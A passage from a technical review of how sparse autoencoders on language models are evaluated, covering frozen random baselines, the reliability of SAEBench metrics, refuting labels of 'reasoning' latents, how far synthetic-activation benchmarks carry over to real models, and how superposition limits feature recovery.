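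The exception was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which switches off the latents most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that category gets worse while classifiers for other categories don't. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues caution against comparing TPP scores between models, because classifiers trained on the random model are much less accurate to begin with. They designed most of their metrics to compare different SAEs on the same model.

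### Frozen SAEs on a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping the trained language model and randomising part of the SAE. They use three baselines:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. Training can change only when the latents fire and how strongly.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above.
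- The **frozen encoder** keeps the random encoder weights, which largely fix the inputs that make each latent fire. Training can change the firing thresholds and the directions.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They measured explained variance and three proxy metrics. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents, and a second copy used the description to separate 50 text sequences that activated the latent from 50 that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. For sparse probing, they used one latent and then five to predict properties such as the topic of a news story.

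The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some latent values for one word with those for another. If the researcher transfers the right values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the other facts unchanged.

The baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures don't all belong to the same baseline, however, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 show:

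| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder is close to the trained SAE on probing with one latent but far behind on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does better on editing than on probing. On each proxy metric, at least one of the three SAEs with a heavily restricted component comes close to the trained SAE, but none of them does so on every metric. These results are a reason not to treat a high score on any single metric as proof of real features, though they give less reason to doubt an SAE that does well on all the metrics at once.

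Chance explains part of the baselines' success. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents, and sparse probing picks whichever one best detects the property. With that many random latents, Korznikov and colleagues argue, some will correlate with almost any concept. This kind of selection can't explain the interpretability scores, because the researchers scored randomly drawn latents. The frozen encoder did worse on these scores, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7, while the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88.

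### How much the frozen SAEs still learn

Shi and colleagues point out that the baselines remove only part of what an SAE learns. Biases, thresholds and whichever weights are not frozen still receive training. The soft-frozen decoder in particular can learn more than its name suggests. A direction at the limit of its range has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is its random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions $r$ is almost perpendicular to nearly every feature, so training could choose $u$ to point along one and reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically manage only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within any latent's permitted range is below $10^{-315}$, but this rules out only full alignment. The baseline shows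 that an SAE can score well with inaccurate directions, which may still be partly learned.

A tighter restriction further supports their argument. When they required each latent to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, a latent could reach a similarity of at most about 0.31 with a typical feature, which cut the room for learning by about half. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

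Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times and found that the fully trained version was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. With five latents, the gap to the best baseline widened in five of the six combinations of model layer and architecture, and ranged from 3.0% to 7.9%. One interpretation is that training improves how well latents represent a concept together more than it improves the best single latent. Korznikov and colleagues consider the gaps too small to justify relying on the metric, and add that people who label and edit individual latents need each latent to be meaningful on its own.

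The causal editing result depends heavily on the layer. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every SAE scored around 0.5, whether trained or frozen. An edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.5, because it always fails to change the intended fact and always leaves the others alone. One frozen SAE for Llama reconstructed nothing and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on causal editing, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. Shi and colleagues note that only the layer-12 comparison is informative. They also cite a circuit experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which SAEs trained on the task clearly beat ones with frozen directions, so some tests can detect learned directions.

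### Whether the metrics are reliable

A good metric should also give the same result twice, and should rise as an SAE learns. In May 2026 Chanin audited six SAEBench metrics for these and other properties. He first ran each metric five times on one published SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two single runs have to differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\, s$$

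before the difference is significant at the 5% level. Some of the results were:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

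Chanin's SAE came from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as Korznikov and colleagues' main results, so his thresholds are a rough guide to interpreting their gaps. The 0.03 gap in interpretability is larger than the noise, but the 0.03 gap in sparse probing is not. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, has a threshold of 0.004, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the metrics he tested.

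Early training checkpoints can serve as another negative control, since they contain less learned structure than the finished SAE. Chanin saved 28 checkpoints from each of four SAEs. When he switched off 500 latents, TPP and spurious correlation removal scores both fell as training continued. Spurious correlation removal scores fell on two of the four SAEs even with the standard ten latents. Someone who used these scores to decide when to stop training would sometimes stop near the start.

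Noise matters most when researchers compare similar SAEs, which is how they usually try to improve a design. When Chanin compared his four Matryoshka variants, a different one scored best under each of the three random seeds on several metrics, including probing with one latent. The average correlation between different metrics' rankings was also only 0.08 for these variants, compared with 0.44 for very different SAEs.

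A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check this only on synthetic data, where spurious correlation removal ranked his ideal SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. At its standard setting, TPP was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with the accuracy of the SAE's directions on features within the SAE's range. As a negative control, Chanin also computed TPP on features too rare for the SAE to have latents for. A good metric should show no correlation there, but TPP's correlation was 0.42.

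Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. Both also declined during training on Gemma, so the evidence against them doesn't come only from synthetic data. But the strength of the synthetic evidence depends on the details of the data. When Chanin changed the synthetic model in reasonable ways, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and the accuracy of the directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

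The synthetic check could not cover interpretability scores or causal editing, which requires a working language model. These are two of the metrics on which frozen SAEs came closest to trained ones. Both give repeatable scores, but researchers don't know how closely those scores follow the share of real features in a dictionary.

### Refuting the label of a single latent

Researchers use frozen baselines to compare average scores. If the average is 0.90 for a trained SAE and 0.87 for a frozen one, the trained SAE might have slightly better latents throughout or a few much better ones, and the comparison doesn't show which latents are better. Decoys, which researchers mix in with the candidates, are meant to add an estimate of the error rate. To learn about a particular latent, a researcher can look for counterexamples to its proposed meaning.

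Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing their activity on step-by-step solutions with their activity on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions often contain words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that only detects those words would show the same difference.

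A simplified model shows why an SAE might favour the words. Suppose that reasoning text always adds a fixed cue of strength $a$ to the activations, plus a varied component of overall strength $b$ spread over $k-1$ perpendicular directions, so that each of its coefficients has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. An L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ sets every coefficient smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the rest by $\lambda/2$. With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty only shrinks the cue to 0.9. If the varied component covers 100 directions, its typical coefficient is 0.1, which equals the cutoff. If it covers 2,500, the typical coefficient is 0.02, and the penalty removes almost all of the component. Ma and colleagues present this model as motivation for their tests, not as a description of how real SAEs train.

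Ma and colleagues studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens that activated each latent most into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects, and the researchers classified each latent by its strongest result across several ways of inserting tokens, which raises the percentages. In the main models, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect.

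They then examined 248 of the latents that had passed. For each one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the latent detected and tried to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that strongly activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. It had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

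Even a good latent might fail this test. Latents for the first letter of a word, for example, match a real property but miss some cases and fire wrongly in others, so a determined search would find counterexamples to them too. Running the same procedure on latents known to match a real feature would show how often it rejects good ones. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents. A model could still represent reasoning across many latents, or one latent could mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning.

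Refuting a label in this way usually doesn't lower the ceiling on precision, $1 - f/D$, because $f$ counts only directions that match no true feature. Ma and colleagues showed that the label "reasoning" was wrong, but a latent that fires on "Let's break down" may still match a feature the model has for such openings. To count a direction in $f$, a researcher would have to show that it matches nothing the model represents, under any description. Even if all 100 candidates from one of the Gemma SAEs matched no true feature, the ceiling for its 16,384 latents would fall only to 99.4%.

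Refutations limit the possible precision much more when the list of labelled latents is short. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, on a set of mathematics problems, inserted tokens activated 45 of the 100 candidates. Ma and colleagues picked 20 of the other 55 at random and refuted them all. If the tests are sound, at most 35 of the 100 can be reasoning features. The random choice allows a tighter estimate. If seven or more of the 55 were genuine, the chance of drawing none of them in 20 picks would be under 4%, so probably no more than about 6% of the list is correctly labelled. Even if some latents had survived, the lower bound on precision would still be zero, because ten rounds of failed attempts by one language model to refute a label don't prove that it is right.

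## Whether results on synthetic activations carry over to real ones

To estimate SAE precision on a language model from precision on fully synthetic activations, a researcher has to argue that the synthetic vectors resemble the model's activations in every way that affects an SAE. Shi and colleagues point out that this requires knowing how the model's features are distributed and represented, which nobody knows. But researchers have measured some properties of real activations, and these measurements often suggest whether synthetic scores are too high or too low.

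### The number and frequency of features

The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench appears on 0.05% of inputs, or about 100,000 times in the 200 million vectors recommended for training an SAE. A language model could have much rarer features. A feature for a small town mentioned once in ten million tokens would appear only about 50 times in the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used to train SAEs on Gemma.

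Researchers can count how often an SAE's latents fire, but these counts don't cover the features the SAE missed. Korznikov and colleagues based the second version of their synthetic data on the long-tailed frequencies that others had seen in practice. Its features range in frequency from one input in 16 to one in about 316,000, and SAEs recovered between 7% and 43% of them, depending on the architecture. If real features have a similar tail, scores on SynthSAEBench are too high.

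The total number of features matters in two ways. With more features per latent, an SAE is more likely to mix them, which would make real models harder than the benchmark. More features also overlap more, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the overlap between nearest neighbours grows only as $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, where $N$ is the number of features and $D$ the number of dimensions. Going from 16,384 features to 1.6 million raises the overlap by about a fifth, and doubling the dimensions more than offsets that increase. A large model could therefore have far more features than the benchmark and still have less overlap between them.

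An SAE's task also depends on how many features are active at once, which is 34 on average in SynthSAEBench and 20 in Korznikov and colleagues' data. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to estimate this number for real models. They broke activations into sparse sums and computed a score from the loss and the size of the coefficients. On synthetic data, the score matched the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. Token embeddings from several small language models scored much lower than Gaussian noise, which suggests that the embeddings are sparse.

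The method can't confirm a setting of 34 because the score stops responding in that range. Deng and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because a sparse sum then starts to look Gaussian. Because they calibrated the score on synthetic data, it is reliable for real models only if that data was realistic.

### Correlation and hierarchy

Korznikov and colleagues' features fire independently of one another. SynthSAEBench arranges its features in hierarchies and adds weak random correlations between them. The random numbers it uses to determine whether two features fire typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative.

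Properties of real text are related in more organised ways than those of synthetic data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, measured which words occur together in Wikipedia and found, for example, that "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". A model's features are not words, but the features of a model trained on such text probably have similar correlations.

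When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features in their benchmark, explained variance rose for every architecture except Matryoshka, firing F1 fell slightly, and the effect on MCC was mixed. SAEs can improve reconstruction by merging features that appear together, but this makes the latents worse detectors. Strong correlations in a real model would therefore tend to raise an SAE's explained variance while making its latents worse. The measured effect was small, but the two suspect that overlap and hierarchy hid most of it.

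### Random and learned directions

In both synthetic datasets, a feature's direction is unrelated to its meaning. For example, the direction for "December" is no closer to the one for "Christmas" than to the one for "carburettor". Prieto and colleagues studied what happens when a network learns the directions. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, using the words as a complete list of known features. They then trained a small network to compress each chunk's record into a few hundred numbers and rebuild it.

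The network gave related words similar directions. Interference between them is then useful, because "December" in a text adds to the evidence for "Christmas". In 81% of the texts that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better than when it received the word alone. A negative bias and a ReLU filtered out most false signals from similar texts that didn't contain the word. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in some language models.

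This clustering was strongest when the network had 200 dimensions. It weakened at 800 and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language-model training. They did not test language models, but researchers have seen similar clusters in them.

Clustering could raise or lower a recovery score. If two features often appear together and have similar directions, an SAE is more likely to merge them into one latent, which makes recovery harder. But the usual matching rule is also more likely to count the merged latent as a match for both features. A latent halfway between two directions with cosine similarity $c$ has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each, which exceeds a threshold of 0.8 whenever $c$ is above 0.28. Nearest neighbours in SynthSAEBench have a similarity of only about 0.15, so a merged latent there would match neither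 feature.

### The GPT-2 experiment

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model responds to synthetic activations as it does to real ones. They took a real activation from an early layer of GPT-2 Small and pushed it towards a target in 100 small steps. At each step they measured how far the final layer's activations had moved, and they noted where the change was sharpest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of target:

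| Target | Average step of sharpest change | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| SAE latents, matched on frequency and on similarity to the strongest latent | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| SAE latents, matched on frequency only | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The model's response was most realistic when the synthetic activation had realistic angles between its latents. A random collection of latents imitated real activations poorly, even with the right frequencies. Some of the improvement came from the more structured targets being closer to the starting point.

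In a second test, Giglemiani and colleagues pushed real and synthetic activations in random directions. Small pushes to a real activation hardly changed the model's output, and this plateau may reduce the effect of interference. The plateaus were weaker around all the synthetic activations, including the most structured ones, so the latents and their angles do not account for everything about real activations that affects the model's output.

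The experiment used one layer of a small 2019 model and prompts of only ten tokens. It also measured how the model responds to activations, while an SAE receives only the activation vectors. The missing plateaus show that the synthetic activations were unrealistic, but they don't show whether an SAE would score higher or lower on real ones.

### Curved features

Synthetic generators usually give each feature a single direction. Shi and colleagues review evidence that some properties in language models occupy more than one dimension. For example, days and months lie on circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activation in the plane of the circle had most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation.

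A circle can arise in at least two ways. In Prieto and colleagues' work, the months were twelve separate features that the network arranged by how often they appeared together. In another experiment, they trained a network to predict the geographic direction from one American city to another. The network learned each city's coordinates, although no pair of cities appeared more than once in the data. It kept 93% accuracy when they removed everything except the directions that encoded the coordinates, but its accuracy fell to 22% when they removed only those directions. A generator with straight directions could reproduce the months, but it would have to treat each city as a separate feature to reproduce the map.

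SAEs tend to cover a curved feature with many latents, each of which fires on a small part of it. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on Llama-3.1-8B in which SAEs of five architectures used far more latents for a curve than the number of dimensions it occupied. Under a rule that matches each latent with one straight feature, most of those latents would probably count as false positives. An SAE's precision could therefore be lower on a real model than on synthetic data, though how much lower depends on how one counts a latent that covers only part of a curve.

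### Dark matter

SynthSAEBench activations contain only features and a constant. Real activations may also have a dense component, which is present on most inputs and is not a sum of a few directions. Researchers call whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct its "dark matter", and a dense component could be part of it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used the model

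$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j + \text{Dense}(x),$$

so an SAE's error has three possible sources: the dense component, features the SAE hasn't learned, and mistakes the SAE makes itself.

Shi and colleagues studied published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the activation could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the reconstruction error, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the unexplained variance fell as SAEs grew, along a curve that flattens at about 19%. They caution that this figure is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested and doesn't prove that a floor exists.

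Engels and colleagues wanted to learn how much of the error was dense, so they needed activations with a known dense component. They made these by adding Gaussian noise, as an artificial dense component, to an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise they added. But when they built the vectors from 100,000 random directions instead, the method gave the wrong pattern even without noise. They suggest that random vectors lack the structure of real features.

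So their conclusion about real activations depends on which synthetic data one trusts. Vectors built from SAE latents are probably more realistic than random ones. But they are realistic only to the extent that the latents resemble true features, which synthetic tests are supposed to establish.

If real activations have a large dense component, explained variance on SynthSAEBench is too high. Precision might be too high as well, because an SAE on a real model could use latents to represent the dense component, and those latents would match no feature. These experiments don't show how many latents an SAE would use for this.

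### Massive activations

Language models also produce a few extremely large values at certain positions, often the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. I estimate from SynthSAEBench's settings that its most common feature accounts for about 1% of the variance.

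An SAE can reach a high explained variance by reconstructing that one direction well. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of everything else} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

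The main direction also leads SAEs to learn unreliable latents. A TopK SAE can rebuild it from many different sets of latents whose other components cancel out, and each training run learns a different set. In five of the models, 44 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The latents that shared the main direction made up only about 1% of those that ever fired, so even if all of them were artefacts, they would lower precision by about one percentage point. But they were often at the top of the list of important latents, where researchers tend to look first.

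The problem affected TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs much more than L1 SAEs. In L1 SAEs, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents had a counterpart in another run. Yet L1 SAEs had one of the worst firing scores on SynthSAEBench, where no direction dominates. This result shows that the benchmark can miss a weakness of the architectures that beat L1, but it doesn't reverse the ranking, because agreement between runs doesn't prove that latents are real.

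Delisle and Tan mostly solved the problem by removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards. With this correction, 73% to 99.5% of the top latents recurred in the affected models. The correction also makes real activations more like the synthetic ones. Gemma-2-2B was one of the less affected models before the correction.

### Testing the lower-bound claim

The lower-bound claim depends on SynthSAEBench being easier than a language model in every respect that matters. It is easier because its features are straight and it has no dense component, dominant direction or extremely rare features. But its directions may be more crowded than those of a large model, and because they are arranged randomly, an SAE can't get any help that clustering might provide.

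A method that fails on simple synthetic data can still do well on more complex data. In the first version of Korznikov and colleagues' simpler dataset, all features are equally common and independent, and the SAE has a latent for each one. Matryoshka SAEs found only 0.03% of the features, or one in 3,200, yet they had the best latents of the five architectures on SynthSAEBench. The two studies used different matching rules, but that alone probably doesn't explain the contrast. The simpler data is also much more crowded, with an overlap of about 0.35 between nearest neighbours, so it was not easier in every respect.

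Results from supervised probes are some evidence that SynthSAEBench is not unreasonably hard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best of the standard SAEs. Crowding therefore doesn't prevent a linear readout from detecting these features, but it could still make them harder for SAEs to find, because SAEs are trained without labels.

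The lower-bound claim would be stronger if SAEs also failed with less crowded directions and with clusters like those Prieto and colleagues found. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly tested the first condition by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, but they kept the directions random. For now, a failure on SynthSAEBench is a good reason to investigate an SAE design, but only weak grounds for abandoning it.

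Success on synthetic activations is even less informative about real models. An SAE with perfect precision on SynthSAEBench could still split a curved feature across several latents or use latents to represent a dense component in a real model, because the benchmark contains no curved features or dense components.

### Why the settings can't be calibrated

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence that their results transfer is that the benchmark reproduces five patterns seen in language models:

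- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs have the opposite profile.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.
- Supervised probes detect features better than SAEs do.
- Raising L0 increases firing recall and lowers firing precision.

The last two patterns are weak evidence because one would expect them on almost any data. Probes have labels, and an SAE that fires more often will usually miss less and make more false detections. The first three patterns are more informative because they could have turned out differently, as the Matryoshka result on Korznikov and colleagues' data shows. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchies because earlier work had found that SAEs struggle with them, and Matryoshka SAEs favour general features over specific ones. The success of Matryoshka SAEs on the benchmark is therefore less surprising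 than it would be on data designed without that knowledge.

The comparison also relies on proxy metrics to evaluate SAEs on language models, and Chanin himself later recommended dropping two of them. Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka SAEs still score better on other metrics, so that ranking probably carries over. But precision may not carry over even if the ranking does, since the same SAE could rank first on two datasets with a precision of 90% on one and 20% on the other.

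Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they can't calibrate the benchmark's settings without knowing a language model's true features. The ranking of architectures stayed much the same when they changed the settings, which makes the ranking more credible but also means they can't use it to determine which settings are right.

A researcher could adjust a generator of synthetic activations until its output matches a language model's activations on measurable properties, such as their length, the share of variance in the main direction, or how reconstruction improves with SAE size. Each match would rule out some unrealistic generators. But SAEs can still recover different shares of the true features from generators that match on one measurement. On the two versions of Korznikov and colleagues' data, BatchTopK SAEs explained similar shares of the variance (about 67% and 71%) but found 0.1%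 of the features in one and at least 7% in the other.

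## Whether superposition explains poor recovery

SAEs are designed to undo superposition, so when one recovers few of the true features, superposition is the most obvious possible cause. If overlap between features is the cause, better training won't help much on a model with heavy superposition, but another cause, such as a badly chosen L0, may be easy to fix. Researchers control all of these factors in synthetic data, so they can test how much each one matters.

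### How overlap gets in the way

In a crowded space, even unrelated directions resemble each other. A random direction in $d$ dimensions and the nearest of $N$ others have a cosine similarity of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}.$$

This gives 0.40 for the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used, and 0.16 for the 16,384 features in 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench. The exact averages are slightly lower, about 0.35 and 0.15. Arranging the directions more carefully would hardly reduce the total squared overlap. Shi and colleagues give a minimum for this total among any $N$ directions, and random directions exceed it by only 3% to 5% in these two datasets.

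Similarities of this size are too low to cause false matches at a threshold of 0.8, but many small overlaps can add up. If $k$ features are present at strength 1, the readout of an absent feature has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. This makes Korznikov and colleagues' data much harder to read than the benchmark. Their data has 20 features present in 100 dimensions, which gives a typical size of 0.45, so about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would read at least as strongly as a present one should. The benchmark has 34 features present in 768 dimensions, which gives 0.21, and at least one absent feature would reach full strength on only about one input in 60.

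Decoders that search for the sparsest combination of features can handle more crowding than a linear readout. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions they need grows in proportion to $k\ln(N/k)$. Without the constant factor, this is about 100 for Korznikov and colleagues' data, which has 100 dimensions, and about 210 for the benchmark, which has 768. Even a decoder given the true directions might therefore recover features poorly from Korznikov and colleagues' data.

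Overlap also weakens the training signal. An SAE learns only from its reconstruction error, and in a crowded space the wrong directions can reconstruct well. Suppose that $k$ latents each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the activation and are otherwise random. Their sum, scaled as well as possible, explains a share

$$\frac{kc^2}{1+(k-1)c^2}$$

of it. In 100 dimensions, the 20 best-aligned of 3,200 random directions have a $c$ of about 0.28, so they would explain about 63% of the activation. A similar rough calculation gives only about 70% for the true directions with the same simple encoder, because interference would often make it pick absent features. In the benchmark, 25 of 4,096 random directions would explain only about a fifth, so an SAE has to learn something to reconstruct well.

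### Equal overlap, unequal recovery

Korznikov and colleagues designed their experiment to be harder than earlier synthetic tests. It had 32 times as many features as dimensions, while the earlier tests typically had about twice as many. They drew each feature's direction at random and made the features appear independently of one another, with strengths mostly close to 1. They then trained four SAE architectures with 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and set L0 to 20, the true average number of active features.

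In one version of the data, every feature appeared on one input in 160. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, while the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 and the other two SAEs did about as badly. The three SAEs that did badly explained about 67% of the variance, little more than random directions could. SAEs with frozen random directions also explained more than half the variance of Gemma's activations.

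The overlap was the same for all four architectures, so it can't be the whole cause. A mismatch between the sparsity rule and the data is also unlikely to be the explanation. The number of features on an input varied, usually between about 15 and 25, and BatchTopK failed even though it can adapt to this variation, while TopK succeeded without being able to. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. On this view, the other SAEs failed because training led them to a poor solution.

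Overlap may still have made the failure possible. If the true directions reconstruct only slightly better than random ones, training has only a weak signal toward them, and a small difference between architectures could determine which directions it finds.

In the other version, the most frequent feature appeared in one input in 16 and the rarest in one in about 316,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, although the features overlapped just as much as before. The other three SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and explained about 71% of the variance. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

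The reason is that the most common 43% of the features account for more than 98% of all appearances, so an SAE that ignored the rest would lose very little reconstruction accuracy. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) calls this pattern "prefix recovery", because the SAE recovers only the features at the top of a list ordered by frequency. Its tests vary the frequencies, the number of latents and L0 separately, so their effects can be distinguished.

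Unequal frequencies also helped the three weaker architectures, which had found almost no features when all were equally common. A feature that appears on one input in 16 is evidently common enough for them to learn, even in this crowded space. The effect of frequency therefore depends on the architecture as well as the feature.

### Changing the overlap

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap more directly. They placed the benchmark's 16,384 features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. By the formula above, the similarity between nearest neighbours falls from about 0.28 in the smallest space to about 0.11 in the largest. They kept L0 at 25 and trained longer in the larger spaces, where the SAEs have more weights to learn.

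Crowding the directions into a smaller space lowered explained variance for every architecture except matching pursuit. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance in smaller spaces, but their MCC and firing F1 got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs overfit to the overlap, using chance similarities between directions to improve the reconstruction.

The size of those chance similarities makes this plausible. An SAE with 4,096 random directions that used the best 25 for each input would explain about an eighth of the activation in 1,536 dimensions and nearly half in 256. Matching pursuit can exploit these similarities better than an ordinary encoder because it chooses each latent to fit whatever the earlier ones left over. Superposition harms recovery here, but how much depends on the encoder, and a more powerful encoder can make it worse.

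The benchmark's features remain readable despite the overlap. The supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features had a firing precision of 0.98 and a firing recall of 0.97. Their average F1 was 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best standard SAE.

A probe takes a dot product and applies a threshold, as does a single latent in a JumpReLU encoder. A JumpReLU SAE could therefore use weights that detect these features almost perfectly, but training without labels doesn't find them. Superposition doesn't destroy the information needed to detect the features, at least for the most common quarter of them. This wouldn't hold at every level of crowding. Linear probes would probably do much worse on Korznikov and colleagues' data, where dozens of absent features can produce readings as strong as those of present ones.

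Researchers can't vary the overlap between the true features of an existing language model, but they can measure how crowded an SAE's latents are. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained on 512-dimensional activations with three random seeds at each of three L0 settings. As the title indicates, the crowding around a latent predicts its stability. This suggests that overlap may matter on real activations. However, latents can also be crowded because the SAE has learned several near-copies of one feature, even if the true features overlap little.

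### What the recovery theorems assume

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In the same year, other researchers proved that an SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features. These conclusions look contradictory, but they define recovery differently and rest on different assumptions about the data.

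Cui and colleagues study an SAE that has no biases, uses the same weights to encode and decode, and is trained only to reconstruct its input. The features appear independently and with equal probability. They show that if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, an SAE whose weights equal the true directions minimises the reconstruction error, though it can still get the strengths of the features wrong.

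One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is $(0.5,\ 1.0-0.8) = (0.5,\ 0.2)$. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation perfectly but give feature 2 a fifth of its true strength and miss feature 3 entirely. The activation contains only the difference between features 2 and 3, so even a better encoder could not recover both strengths without further assumptions.

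Every direction in this dictionary is correct, however, so its precision is 100%. Cui and colleagues call this a failure because the SAE does not recover the strengths. They prove that this failure disappears as features become so rare that two almost never appear together. In that case, if the SAE has exactly one latent per feature, the true directions are also the only solution.

That proof requires that no two feature directions overlap positively. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this, which is 200 in Korznikov and colleagues' data and 1,536 in SynthSAEBench. Both datasets have more than ten times that many features, so the theorem can't explain the results on either. For features that aren't sparse enough, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to the dimensions where features overlap most, and report that this improves interpretability.

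*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) provides the positive result. The paper assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features with nonnegative strengths, and it allows more features than dimensions. Its algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires rarely without going silent. The paper proves that this algorithm recovers every true feature if the data follows the assumed model and meets certain conditions.

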